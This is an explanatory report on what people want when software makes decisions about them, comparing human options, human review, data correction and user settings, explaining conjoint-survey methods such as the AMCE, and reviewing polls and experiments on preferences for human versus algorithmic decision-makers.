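# Human Review or Settings: What People Want When a Decision Is Automated

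## What a person can do about an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, with little or no human judgment of the case. Banks use software to refuse loans, and social media companies use it to take down posts and order users' news feeds. Many employers reject applications that nobody has read, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt note in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). Researchers use the term "decision subject" for the person the decision is about, as distinct from onlookers and the people who run the system.

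Contestability is the degree to which a decision subject can challenge a decision and have it changed. Sometimes there is none, as in two cases described in Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), an article from the University of Melbourne. When the pandemic stopped British school exams in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual set final-year grades with an algorithm, and students had no process for appealing against them. After protests, teachers' own assessments replaced the algorithm's. In Houston, seven teachers and their union successfully argued that they could not challenge dismissals based on an algorithmic performance score, because the company behind the score treated its workings as a trade secret.

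A person can usually do something about an automated decision, and laws grant some of the options. These options differ a good deal in when they are available and what they can change.

### Three decisions about one person

Suppose that one person, Ines, runs into three automated decisions in a week.

Her bank refuses her a loan. Before she applied, the bank might have let her choose a loan officer over the software. That is a human option: the choice, before any decision exists, to deal with a person or have a person judge her case. Or the bank might, without asking her, have had a loan officer read the software's recommendation and make the final call. That is human involvement, and Ines need not want it, ask for it or even know about it. It can matter a great deal all the same. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that charged people with benefit fraud and began taking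 money from their wages with no human taking part. A later audit put its error rate at 93 percent, against 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case, according to Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*. (That comparison is no experiment, and 44 percent is still dreadful.)

After the refusal, Ines can ask for human review, in which a person re-examines the decision. Wang and colleagues use the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, describing a human option as a form of "exit" from the automated process and review as a form of "voice" within it.

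The bank may simply have the wrong income for Ines. Data correction means replacing wrong information about her that the decision used. A person who is allowed to correct her data is not necessarily told which data mattered, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on how to explain automated decisions, points out that she may then have to check tens of thousands of items. The paper proposes giving her a short "if-then" statement, such as "if your income had been this much higher, you would have got the loan", which would lead Ines straight to the faulty entry. Once the entry is corrected, a person or the software still has to decide again on her loan. If the data were right all along, it may be best for her to change her circumstances and reapply.

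Two days later a platform removes one of Ines's posts as a threat, though she meant it as a joke. Data correction wouldn't help, because the facts on file are right and the dispute is over what the post meant. A human option seems impractical too, since few people would wait for an employee to read each of their posts. Ines wants review, which can be hard to get. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, cites research by Myers West in which most platforms let users appeal removals, but the 230 users who had appealed ran into difficulties. Some were told they could appeal but not how. Even if a review succeeds, the post comes back after its audience has moved on.

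The news feed is the odd one. Nobody has refused Ines anything; the software works out an order of posts each time she opens the app, and she finds that it gives her too much politics. A reviewer could re-examine this morning's order, but by noon it no longer exists. What would help is a setting, a control with which she changes how the system treats her from then on, without asking anyone. She mutes a topic, or puts the newest posts first, and she is done. (The border with data correction is a little blurry. If the app lists football among her interests and she deletes it, she is correcting data if she never liked football, and using a setting if she did and has had enough.)

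| Option | When it comes | Who acts | Which decision it changes | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human option | Before the decision | She chooses; a person then deals with her | This one | Probably a longer wait |
| Human involvement | During the decision | The organisation assigns a person | This one | No effort; perhaps some delay |
| Human review | After the decision | She asks; a person re-examines | This one, if the reviewer agrees | Delay, effort, an uncertain result |
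| Data correction | Usually after the decision | She finds the error; the organisation replaces the data | Later ones, and this one only if someone reopens it | Finding the error and proving it |
| Setting | At any time | She alone | Only later ones | Finding the control and learning what it does |

How much of this table counts as contesting a decision depends on the definition. Pursuit contrasts European data protection guidance, which suggests an internal review after the decision, with the field of human-computer interaction, where contestability means that people can interact with the system and shape what it decides. The public debate focuses mostly on review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on Australia's framework for AI ethics, found that people imagined contesting an algorithm's decision in the same way as a human's. Few of them considered whether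 procedures built to catch human error and bias would suit software. A system that decides millions of cases could also produce more requests for review than any team could read.

### What "a human" means

If Ines tells a pollster she wants a human, she may mean someone to make the decision, someone to check it, or someone to talk to. A bank could easily give her one of these without the others. For example, a kind employee might explain the refusal by telephone but have no power to change it, while a loan officer might overrule the software without ever speaking to her.

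Proposals for a right to a human mix these up as well. *The right to human decision* sorts the main ones into a right to contest a decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine beforehand, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. It also warns that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is not always clear. Review is itself ambiguous. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* works out four things that might happen once someone contests an automated decision:

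- An employee decides afresh and ignores the software.
- An employee decides with the software's assessment, the person's objections, or both, in view.
- An employee checks the data and the processing, after which the software decides again.
- The software issues a new decision with no human anywhere.

Somebody who asked for "a human" and got the third of these might well feel cheated, even if the new answer was correct.

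The wish to talk to someone gets less attention, though some guidance provides for it. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations, recommends telling people whom to contact about a review, how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider, and giving them a direct way to reach the team responsible. A *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) goes further and calls for a "right to negotiate with a human" after an AI system has decided. It also warns of the "token human", whom an organisation appoints so that its decisions no longer count as fully automated. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser address the same worry, asking whether it matters if humans only appear to be involved. Their examples include real employees who have no meaningful influence on the outcome.

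Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in an automated system might fill, including correcting errors, giving reasons for the decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and linking the system to its users. They argue that policymakers who require a human rarely specify the role, and that without knowing the role, nobody can tell whether adding the human worked. Survey respondents who ask for a human usually don't specify the role either.

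### How researchers measure what people want

Much of the evidence concerns stated preference, which is what people say they want in a survey or a hypothetical choice, rather than what they do. The cheapest way to collect it is to ask whether people agree with a proposal, such as requiring banks to let applicants deal with a person. Because respondents give up nothing by saying yes, their answers don't distinguish someone who would wait three weeks for a loan officer from someone who would not wait three minutes.

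A forced choice can show what people would give up to have a person make the decision. For example, respondents might choose between an answer from software today and an answer from a loan officer in two weeks. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, think that having to choose may make people consider the trade-off more carefully. But respondents have to choose even if they find both offers intolerable, so a forced choice cannot show that anyone finds the preferred offer acceptable. Researchers therefore often ask respondents to rate each offer separately as well.

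Procedural fairness is how fair people find the way a decision was reached, apart from its outcome. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) described a fictional loan process to 267 people, varying whether it included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest. The right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness, but they found no evidence that human oversight did. Such ratings call for caution because people tend to find a process fairer when it favours them, and they can call a process fair without being willing to give up anything to get it.

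A conjoint experiment tests several trade-offs at once by asking people to choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of each feature separately. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each. A table compared the two systems in each pair on six features, including who makes the decision, how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants, whether a human option exists from the start, and whether a human will review a rejection. The job seekers then said which system they would rather have evaluate them.

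The usual result of such an experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced. It is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature moves from its reference level to another level. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), for a feature $j$ with reference level $\ell_0$ and new level $\ell$, it comes to

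$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right]$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the probability that people choose an option and $A_{-j}$ stands for all its other features, over whose random combinations the expectation averages.

The arithmetic is simpler than the formula, as this example with invented numbers shows. Five hundred people each compare four pairs of lending systems and choose one from each pair, so they see 4,000 systems and choose 2,000. Each system either offers human review or does not, and answers either within a day or after two weeks. The four combinations are equally common. Each cell gives the share of systems with that combination that people chose.

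| Invented data | Human review | No human review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a day | 70% | 56% | 14 points |
| Answer after two weeks | 46% | 28% | 18 points |
| Average | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

The AMCE of human review is 0.16, the difference between 58 and 42 percent. (These averages are called marginal means. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 respondents, prioritizes them over AMCEs because they are better suited to showing overall support and comparing groups of people.) Comparing down the table instead of across gives an AMCE of 0.26 for a fast answer, the difference between 63 percent for fast systems and 37 percent for slow ones. So these invented people like human review, but like speed more. They chose the fast system without review more often than the slow one with it, which asking whether they agreed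 with human review could not have revealed.

The 0.16 is an average effect across all pairs, not the share of people who want review. In half of the pairs, both systems offer review or neither does, so the feature cannot affect the choice. Where only one system offered it, 66 percent of choices in this example went to that system. Bansak and colleagues also caution that a positive AMCE does not mean that most people prefer the feature. If 40 of every 100 respondents always chose the system with review (an effect of 0.5 each) and the other 60 leaned slightly against it (−0.07 each), the average would still be about 0.16, even though most respondents leaned against review. The figure also depends on what else the researchers put in the table. If the slow answer had taken two months, the effect of review might have been larger or smaller.

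In Wang and colleagues' study, having a human decide after suggestions from an AI, compared with the AI deciding alone, raised the probability of choice by 0.287. Human review raised it by 0.156 and a human option by 0.129. In the loan experiment, by contrast, human oversight did not change fairness ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their study forced a choice and specified who decides, while the loan study described someone who supervises. If they are right, some of the apparent disagreement about what people want comes from differences in what the researchers asked.

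A conjoint experiment cannot show whether people would act the same way outside it. The job seekers chose among imaginary systems, could not turn down both, and saw each feature described only as "available", with none of the delay and effort that a real review involves. Conjoint results in Switzerland came close to real votes on citizenship, which offers some reassurance, though Bansak and colleagues describe this as one of the only real-world validations they know. Those votes were also about other people, which is quite different from deciding whether to challenge a decision by one's own bank.

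Records of behaviour avoid that problem, since filing an appeal or changing a setting takes effort, but they are poor evidence of motive. If Ines never appeals against the removal of her post, she may not mind, may have failed to find the form, or may think an appeal hopeless, and the platform's count of appeals is the same in each case. Going along with a system does not establish approval either. In the hiring experiment, 7.8 percent of respondents doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but said they intended to apply to employers who use it, though there is no record of whether they did.

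No known study has offered the same people both human review and a setting and recorded which they chose. Most studies examine only one option, so comparing the two means comparing results from experiments with different people and different decisions.

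## How many people say they want a human option

In most recent polls, between two-thirds and four-fifths of people say they want a human somewhere in the process when software handles their case. But some polls measure support for a legal right to a human, some measure personal preference for one, and others measure only discomfort with AI. Headlines often present these as a single demand.

### A legal right to a person

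The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 2,122 American adults that Johns Hopkins University designed and the polling firm SurveyUSA ran online from 29 April to 4 May 2026. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that support for a legal right to deal with a person was highest, at 79 percent, for medicine (including mental health) and for cases where an AI "decides against you". Support was 76 percent for the courts, 74 percent for schools and essential services, and 73 percent for government.

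Most of these items describe a human option, while the one about an AI deciding against someone is closer to human review. That item drew as much support as any other, but respondents could endorse every item, so we can't tell from the figures whether they would rather have a human option or human review. They also gave up nothing by endorsing an item. Support varied surprisingly little by domain, with only six points between government and medicine. This may reflect a general preference for having a person available more than a judgment about courts or schools in particular.

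It is also a little unclear what right they were endorsing. Neither The Independent nor the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Want More AI Regulations* gives the question's wording, and the two describe the right differently. The first refers to a legal right to interact with a real person, while the second refers to laws that would let people opt out of dealing with AI, and then says that 79 percent "want to deal with humans" in medical care. But someone can want the right to a human doctor and hardly ever use it. The Independent's headline applies the finding to customer support, which is not among the domains the article lists, unless "essential services" covers it.

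The survey shows that some people who feel positive about AI also support the right, so dislike of AI can't fully explain that support. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, roughly a third of respondents felt positive about AI, a third negative and a third mixed. Even if everyone in the negative and mixed groups supported a right to a human in medicine, they would make up only about 67 percent of respondents. The remaining 12 points of support would have to come from people who feel positive about AI, which is more than a third of that group. The true share is probably higher, since it's unlikely that everyone in the other two groups supported the right.

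### Appeals and human review by name

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They used a panel whose members the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had invited at random, which makes the sample more reliable than those of most online polls. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 65 percent said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. For information about how an AI had reached a decision, the figure was 61 percent, and for laws and regulations it was 72 percent.

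This question is about comfort, which is different from support for a right. Someone might think that everybody should be able to appeal and still feel no better about AI for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, introduces the 65 percent figure as support for "the right to appeal". NatCen describes it as people whose comfort would increase if they could appeal "to a human", although the report's summary mentions no human. Specifying a human matters because software can also decide an appeal.

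Many of them had also never heard of the systems they were judging. Only 18 percent knew that AI could assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24 percent knew it was used to judge whether someone will repay a loan. Concern about the welfare use nevertheless rose to 59 percent, from 44 percent in the previous survey in 2022/23.

Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), asked explicitly about "appeal with human review" in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*. Their online survey covered regular internet users in 44 countries. Respondents chose, from six measures, the two that would most increase their trust in government AI. About a third chose appeal with human review, and about as many chose each of public performance reporting and regular independent audits.

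A third is lower than the Johns Hopkins figures, but these respondents could choose only two of the six measures. It isn't especially high either, because each measure would have received a third if everyone had chosen at random, and the actual results ranged only from 23 to 34 percent. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that citizens favour visible safeguards, such as human review, over technical ones. That may be right, but the gaps are small, and the question doesn't measure how many people would want human review if they didn't have to give up another measure to choose it.

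Evidence on appeals is harder to find from outside America and Britain, partly because research on attitudes to AI focuses so heavily on a few countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that 28 percent covered the United States, while Japan, India and South Korea accounted for about 6 percent each. Only 18 of the studies dealt specifically with automated decision-making.

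### When respondents can choose something in between

When people are asked whether they want a human or a machine, they can't choose anything in between, though many seem to think of decisions as one or the other anyway. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* describes focus groups for Britain's data protection regulator. Participants generally knew little about how automated decision systems work and often saw decisions as either human or automated.

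When surveys offer AI with human review as a middle answer, many people choose it. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 whether they were open to AI doing each of eight tasks alone, to AI doing it if a human does a final review, or to neither. The table gives the percentage choosing each answer; the rest were unsure or did not answer.

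| Task | AI alone | AI with a human's final review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Explaining lab results | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Analysing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Deciding on an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 |
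| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |

Here the domain matters a great deal. Adding the last two columns gives the share who want a human at least to check the result, and it rises from 62 percent for scheduling to 88 percent for diagnosis. Human review is the most common answer for every task except insurance claims, where more people want no AI at all. (The "review" in this table is a kind of human involvement, since it happens whether or not the patient asks.)

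The insurance claim is the item most like the loan refusal or the rejected job application, because an organisation decides whether someone gets what she asked for. Opposition is about as strong in other decisions of this kind. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 American adults about decisions on parole, loans, hiring, university places and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would leave the final decision to an unsupervised AI, and between 45 and 54 percent said that AI should have no part in it. In hiring, 34 percent would accept AI as an assistant, compared with 26 percent in parole decisions.

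When given that choice, about half of Americans would keep AI out of the decision for everyone, including applicants who might prefer it because it answers sooner. This is stronger than a human option, which leaves the software running for anyone who doesn't mind it. Pollsters who ask only about a right to a human count these respondents as supporters of that right, although it would give them less than they want.

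People who choose the middle answer can also be counted either as wanting a human or as accepting AI. Carrasco and colleagues report that 65 percent of respondents want a human involved in government services, and that 65 percent are comfortable with AI in them. Both totals appear to include people who would have AI handle simple services and humans handle complex ones. Since 22 percent would leave everything to AI, this group is about 43 percent of respondents. BCG, which urged governments in its report not to stand still, opened its press release by saying that citizens are increasingly ready for governments to embrace AI.

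Answers in the same survey differed by region. In Europe, more than a third preferred that humans handle both simple and complex services, with or without AI support. In the Middle East and Africa, 78 percent were open to dealing with AI directly, at least for simple services, as were about two-thirds in the Asia-Pacific region. The survey did not include people who are rarely online, who presumably have the most reason to want a human at the counter.

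One item was specifically about automated decisions, and 52 percent of respondents were comfortable with them while 41 percent were not. That was the least favourable balance of the nine government uses in the survey. However, the item mentioned only decisions "to grant approval or access" to public services, not refusals, whereas the Johns Hopkins item was about an AI deciding against someone. Part of the gap between 52 percent comfort in the first item and 79 percent support for a human in the second may be because people mind automated approvals less than automated refusals.

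### Discomfort with AI

Discomfort is the easiest of these attitudes to measure and probably the least informative about what people want done. In the survey behind the table above, 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent said they would be comfortable. Yet 66 percent were open to AI analysing medical scans, mostly with a human's final review. So at least 26 percent were both uncomfortable with their doctor using AI and open to it analysing scans.

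People seem considerably less open to AI when the question doesn't mention a human check. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* describes a January 2026 poll of 1,007 American adults for Ohio State University's medical centre, in which 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. A larger share of Pew's respondents, who could add a human reviewer, were open to AI for every medical task in the table except insurance decisions. The polls also differ in other ways, so this only hints that the wording caused the gap. But respondents who hear "AI in your care" have to guess whether a doctor is still involved, and many may guess wrong.

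Knowing that people are uncomfortable also doesn't tell us much about which remedy would help. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 63 percent wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, three times as many as were comfortable with the say they had. More say could mean a human option, but it could equally mean a setting, such as a box in the patient's online account that turns off AI note-taking for all future visits. The question doesn't distinguish between the two, so a headline may describe someone who would be happy with the setting as demanding a human. Either remedy would be of limited use to the 46 percent who weren't sure whether their providers had ever used AI on them. That may be why 72 percent, an even larger share than wanted more say, called it extremely or very important that providers tell them.

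### Correcting wrong data

The highest figure in any of these surveys is for the chance to correct wrong information, not for human review. In May 2024 the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,022 American adults for Consumer Reports, asking them to imagine that an AI had helped decide whether they got a job interview. *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* reports that 91 percent would want the chance to correct the information about them if the AI had relied partly on incorrect information, and 83 percent would want to know what information it had used.

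The 91 and 79 percent figures don't show that people want data correction more than they want a person. Respondents to the correction question were asked to assume that the data were wrong and that they had found out, which left little reason to say no. A fairer comparison would leave open whether the data were at fault, as most real refusals do. Consumer Reports also campaigns for a legal right to correct such data, so it had an interest in a large number.

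The figure is still useful because correcting data can solve some problems that people might take to a human. Consumer Reports mentions tenants who sued the makers of screening software after it confused them with people who had criminal convictions and similar names. A sympathetic employee who still relied on the wrong record would not have helped them. The survey did not cover who should make the correction, or whether a person should then decide the case again.

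The same respondents agreed less about the systems themselves. According to Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*, 45 percent would be very uncomfortable with a program having a role in a job interview, and 39 percent with one deciding whether they qualified for a loan or screening them as tenants. About a third would be very uncomfortable with hospitals using AI to help with diagnosis and treatment. Many people who could tolerate the system would therefore still want to correct its data.

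### Two customer-service polls

The most quotable numbers come from polls about customer service, and companies with something to sell pay for many of these polls. AnswerConnect (2026), which provides businesses with people to answer their phones, reported that 85 percent of consumers prefer to speak to a real person, up from 83 percent six months earlier, and that only 5 percent prefer AI. The company surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. It offers the full results on a web page where it asks visitors to pledge "people not bots".

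Tom's Guide's *Nearly 70% of holiday shoppers would give AI a chance* (2026) reports a poll of 1,087 American consumers by PolyAI, which sells AI voice assistants. In the poll, 69.4 percent said they would speak to an AI voice assistant instead of waiting for a human representative if they were guaranteed no wait.

Both numbers could easily be accurate. AnswerConnect reports which kind of agent people prefer, without mentioning a wait for either. PolyAI asked people to choose between waiting for a person and using an AI immediately. If the same people had answered both polls and given the same percentages, at least 54 percent would have said both that they prefer a person and that they would take the AI. Those answers are consistent, because someone can prefer a person but not want to wait for one.

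AnswerConnect didn't ask how many minutes people would wait for the person they prefer, and PolyAI didn't ask whether people would choose a person or an automated agent if both answered at once. Either question could have produced results that hurt the company that left it out. PolyAI's question also didn't specify how long the wait for a person would be, so respondents had to imagine one, possibly based on their last long wait on hold. Experiments that vary the wait or the error rate give a better indication of what people would choose.

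Nearly 68 percent of respondents in PolyAI's poll also said they would be comfortable with voice AI if it could transfer them to a human when necessary. They may rarely ask for the transfer, but they want it available in case the machine gets stuck. Offering this costs a company much less than putting a person on every call.

All of this concerns customer service, such as help with a lost parcel, rather than decisions such as whether to approve a loan. A caller who prefers a human mostly wants someone to understand her problem, which doesn't mean she wants a human to judge her creditworthiness.

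### Tasks people would hand over themselves

People also decide how much to leave to AI when they are in charge. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Each respondent considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, drawn at random from a pool of 45. The main question was how much of each task they would hand over to an AI that could do all of it, on a five-point scale from "none" to "the entire amount".

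Of the 2,601 answers, 15 percent were for handing over everything and 16 percent for handing over nothing, with the rest in between. Answers varied widely by area. For mental health and emotional support, 32 percent were for handing over nothing, compared with 10 percent for travel. Communication, which included tasks such as translation and scheduling appointments, had the highest share for handing over everything, at 25 percent. Answers on personal finance were divided, with 17 percent for everything and 19 percent for nothing.

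Respondents who wanted at least some automation then described in their own words how the AI should work. They usually asked for help with the task (66 percent of answers) or for the AI to carry it out (48 percent), and often for both. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8 percent of answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Far larger shares choose human review when a pollster offers it, which suggests that oversight is less prominent in people's minds than those polls imply. The comparison is loose, since people who wanted no AI never saw the question, and some who did may have thought their own approval too obvious to mention.

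A more basic difference is that the human who stays in control in this study is the respondent herself. If she tells her agent to check with her before spending money, she has changed a setting rather than asked for an employee to deal with her, and the agent has only the power over her that she gave it. By contrast, when a bank automates a decision about someone, the bank chooses the software and that person is affected by the result. So the study isn't evidence for a right to a human, though it shows that people who use AI willingly still limit its role depending on the task. The respondents were also enthusiasts, with 62 percent holding a positive view of AI and 88 percent considering themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

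### Party, age and experience with AI

Support for safeguards differs little by party. According to The Independent, Johns Hopkins found that demand for a right to a human crossed party lines, though the news reports give party figures only for another proposal, a tax on AI companies. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. They were this close even though, between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. In Britain, NatCen reports that people across the political spectrum would feel more comfortable if laws governed AI. The Rutgers and NatCen questions are about regulation in general, so they support the claim about a right to a human only indirectly.

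The results by age are more puzzling. In the Johns Hopkins survey, 41 percent of adults under 30 felt positive about AI, compared with 18 percent of those aged 60 and over. But in Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), young people were the most uncomfortable with doctors using AI for diagnosis and treatment, at 68 percent, compared with 57 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the Consumer Reports survey, older people were more uncomfortable with AI in job interviews, loans and tenant screening. Nobody seems to have a good explanation, and it would be unwise to guess what an age group wants in one domain from its view of AI in general. The results by income are more predictable. 65 percent of Americans with lower incomes were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI, compared with 49 percent of those with upper incomes.

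People who use AI a lot tend to like it more. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 80 percent of skilled daily users in the Johns Hopkins survey were optimistic about it, against 24 percent of people who had tried it only a handful of times. But frequent users aren't necessarily readier to do without protection. One of the Johns Hopkins researchers said he was surprised that daily users also wanted regulation, and in the Rutgers survey 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as in the whole population. Experience with the particular task may matter more than general use. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate slightly more of it, by about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. How often they used AI in general made no clear difference. Trust in the agent mattered much more, and each extra point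 of trust on a five-point scale went with almost half a point more automation.

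## What people will give up to have a human decide

Asking for a human costs nothing in a poll. Outside one, it may mean a longer wait, a higher price or a greater chance of a mistake. Researchers who study these trade-offs have reached results that seem to contradict each other. Strong majorities in six countries preferred a human decision-maker in one survey, while in another, Americans chose the algorithm slightly more than half the time. (In this research an "algorithm" is any formula or program that produces a forecast or a decision.)

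### Six countries and four thousand Americans

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. Some participants got no further information. Others read a brief account of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both.

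A strong majority in every country preferred the human. Describing the human's expertise increased that majority by 3 percentage points, and describing the algorithm's data reduced it by 11. Giving both descriptions reduced it by 8, the sum of the two separate effects. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that information alone has fairly little effect. Experience seems to matter more. Among people with good experiences of algorithms, the preference for a human reversed once they read about the algorithm's data.

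None of these descriptions included what a participant would gain or lose. Someone who learns that an algorithm uses a lot of data may guess that it makes fewer mistakes, but she doesn't know how many fewer or whether she would get her answer sooner.

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch told people how a human and an algorithm compared before asking which they wanted to decide. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, paid them 50 cents each and obtained 3,971 usable responses. Each respondent imagined facing one of four decisions: whether a bank would lend to them, whether they could join a clinical trial of a promising treatment for a disease they had, whether they were liable for a civil traffic fine, or whether they would win a coffee shop's gift card. The survey software randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm.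 It then compared the two on error rate (high, low or unknown), speed, price and access to private data, and asked whether the respondent wanted to switch. The traffic fine, for example, was either $250 whoever decided, or $200 with the algorithm and $300 with the human.

Overall, 52.2 percent chose the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch say this challenges legal scholars who assume people always want a human involved.

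However, the average depends heavily on the options respondents were offered. The algorithm was sometimes cheaper or faster than the human, but never more expensive or slower. About three-quarters of respondents saw an algorithm with at least one of these advantages. The table gives the percentage who chose the algorithm for each combination of price and speed.

| | Same speed | Algorithm faster |
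|---|---|---|
| Same price | 38 | 47 |
| Algorithm cheaper, or pays more | 57 | 66 |

These four figures average 52 percent. If some respondents had seen a human who was cheaper or faster, the average would presumably have been lower, and the headline might have been that Americans prefer humans. When the algorithm had no advantage in price or speed, 62 percent chose the human, and 65 percent did when the error rates were also unknown.

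That last condition is the closest to the question Kaiser and colleagues asked without further information, and it too produced a clear majority for the human. So the two studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. People who know nothing about how a human and an algorithm compare tend to pick the human, and many of them change their minds when the algorithm offers them something. (Bambauer and Risch write that an algorithm which was "either faster or cheaper" was enough to turn the 65 percent around. Their other figures suggest that it had to be both.)

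Other differences between the studies probably matter too. Bambauer and Risch acknowledge that people who earn money through an online platform may be unusually comfortable with software. They also limited their study to everyday decisions, leaving out matters such as criminal sentencing, whereas most of the six-country scenarios were about serious risks. Some evidence suggests that samples or scenarios can change the result independently of price or speed. In *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), and again in *In Praise of Computation* (2025), Sunstein and Reisch reported that the people they tested split about evenly when given no information. Both then worked on the six-country study, which asked much the same simple question and found that a strong majority preferred humans.

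The table also shows that 34 percent still chose the human when the algorithm was both cheaper and faster. The money was hypothetical, though, which made it easy to give up. About half of all respondents also had a human as the default, so some of the 34 percent may just have kept it.

### A human, or the final say

People who turn down an algorithm may dislike machines, or they may dislike losing control over the decision. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments that separate these motives, each with about 210 British adults. They note that in work from 2023, people were more willing to use an algorithm that offered better results or left them some control.

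In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of a human expert or an algorithm. Each either gave advice and let the participant decide, or made the investment automatically. Each promised a return of either 3 or 21 percent. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

The average answer was 3.75, which wasn't significantly different from the midpoint of 4. The promised returns accounted for 20 to 26 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 1 or 2 percent for control. In the second experiment, participants received a real pound to invest. The returns mattered about as much as before, and control made no significant difference.

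People may still care about control over their money. They stood to lose control of only a pound, and a return of 21 percent is seven times one of 3 percent. Control might have mattered far more to them if the choice had been between 9 and 11 percent.

The third experiment was about dating. A human matchmaker or an algorithm would pick a partner with either 75 or 95 percent accuracy, and would either recommend the match or decide on it. This time control accounted for 13 to 15 percent of the variation, and accuracy for 8 to 10 percent. Participants slightly preferred the human, with an average answer of 3.5. But when only the algorithm left them the final say, the average rose to 5.55, well on the algorithm's side of the scale. When only the human did, it fell to 2.22.

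So in dating, at least, many people would prefer an algorithm they can overrule to a human they can't. A pollster who asked only whether they wanted a human or a machine would have missed this. But Schaap and colleagues studied a helper that participants pick for their own purposes. A bank deciding on a loan can't leave the final say to the applicant, so having a human decide may be the closest she can get to control.

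### Who performs better, and at what

Bambauer and Risch described accuracy as a single error rate, but different kinds of mistakes harm different people. A judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime harms the victim, while a judge who detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble harms the defendant. A decision-maker's false positive rate is the share of people who posed no problem that it refuses or detains.

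Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, showed about 9,000 respondents pairs of decision-makers in a conjoint experiment. The decisions were whether to release defendants before trial and whether to approve bank loans. Each decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm and came with three figures: the rate of crime or loan default among the people it approved, and its false positive rates for white people and for minorities. The study used the gap between the two false positive rates to measure fairness. For example, if a decision-maker refused loans to 10 percent of the white applicants who would have repaid and 18 percent of the minority applicants who would have repaid, the gap was 8 points.

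Efficiency, here meaning a low rate of crime or default, mattered most to respondents, and fairness mattered least. This held for both decisions and for both human and algorithmic decision-makers. According to Bansak and Paulson, people disagree strongly about whether humans or algorithms perform better in the real world, but they want much the same performance from both.

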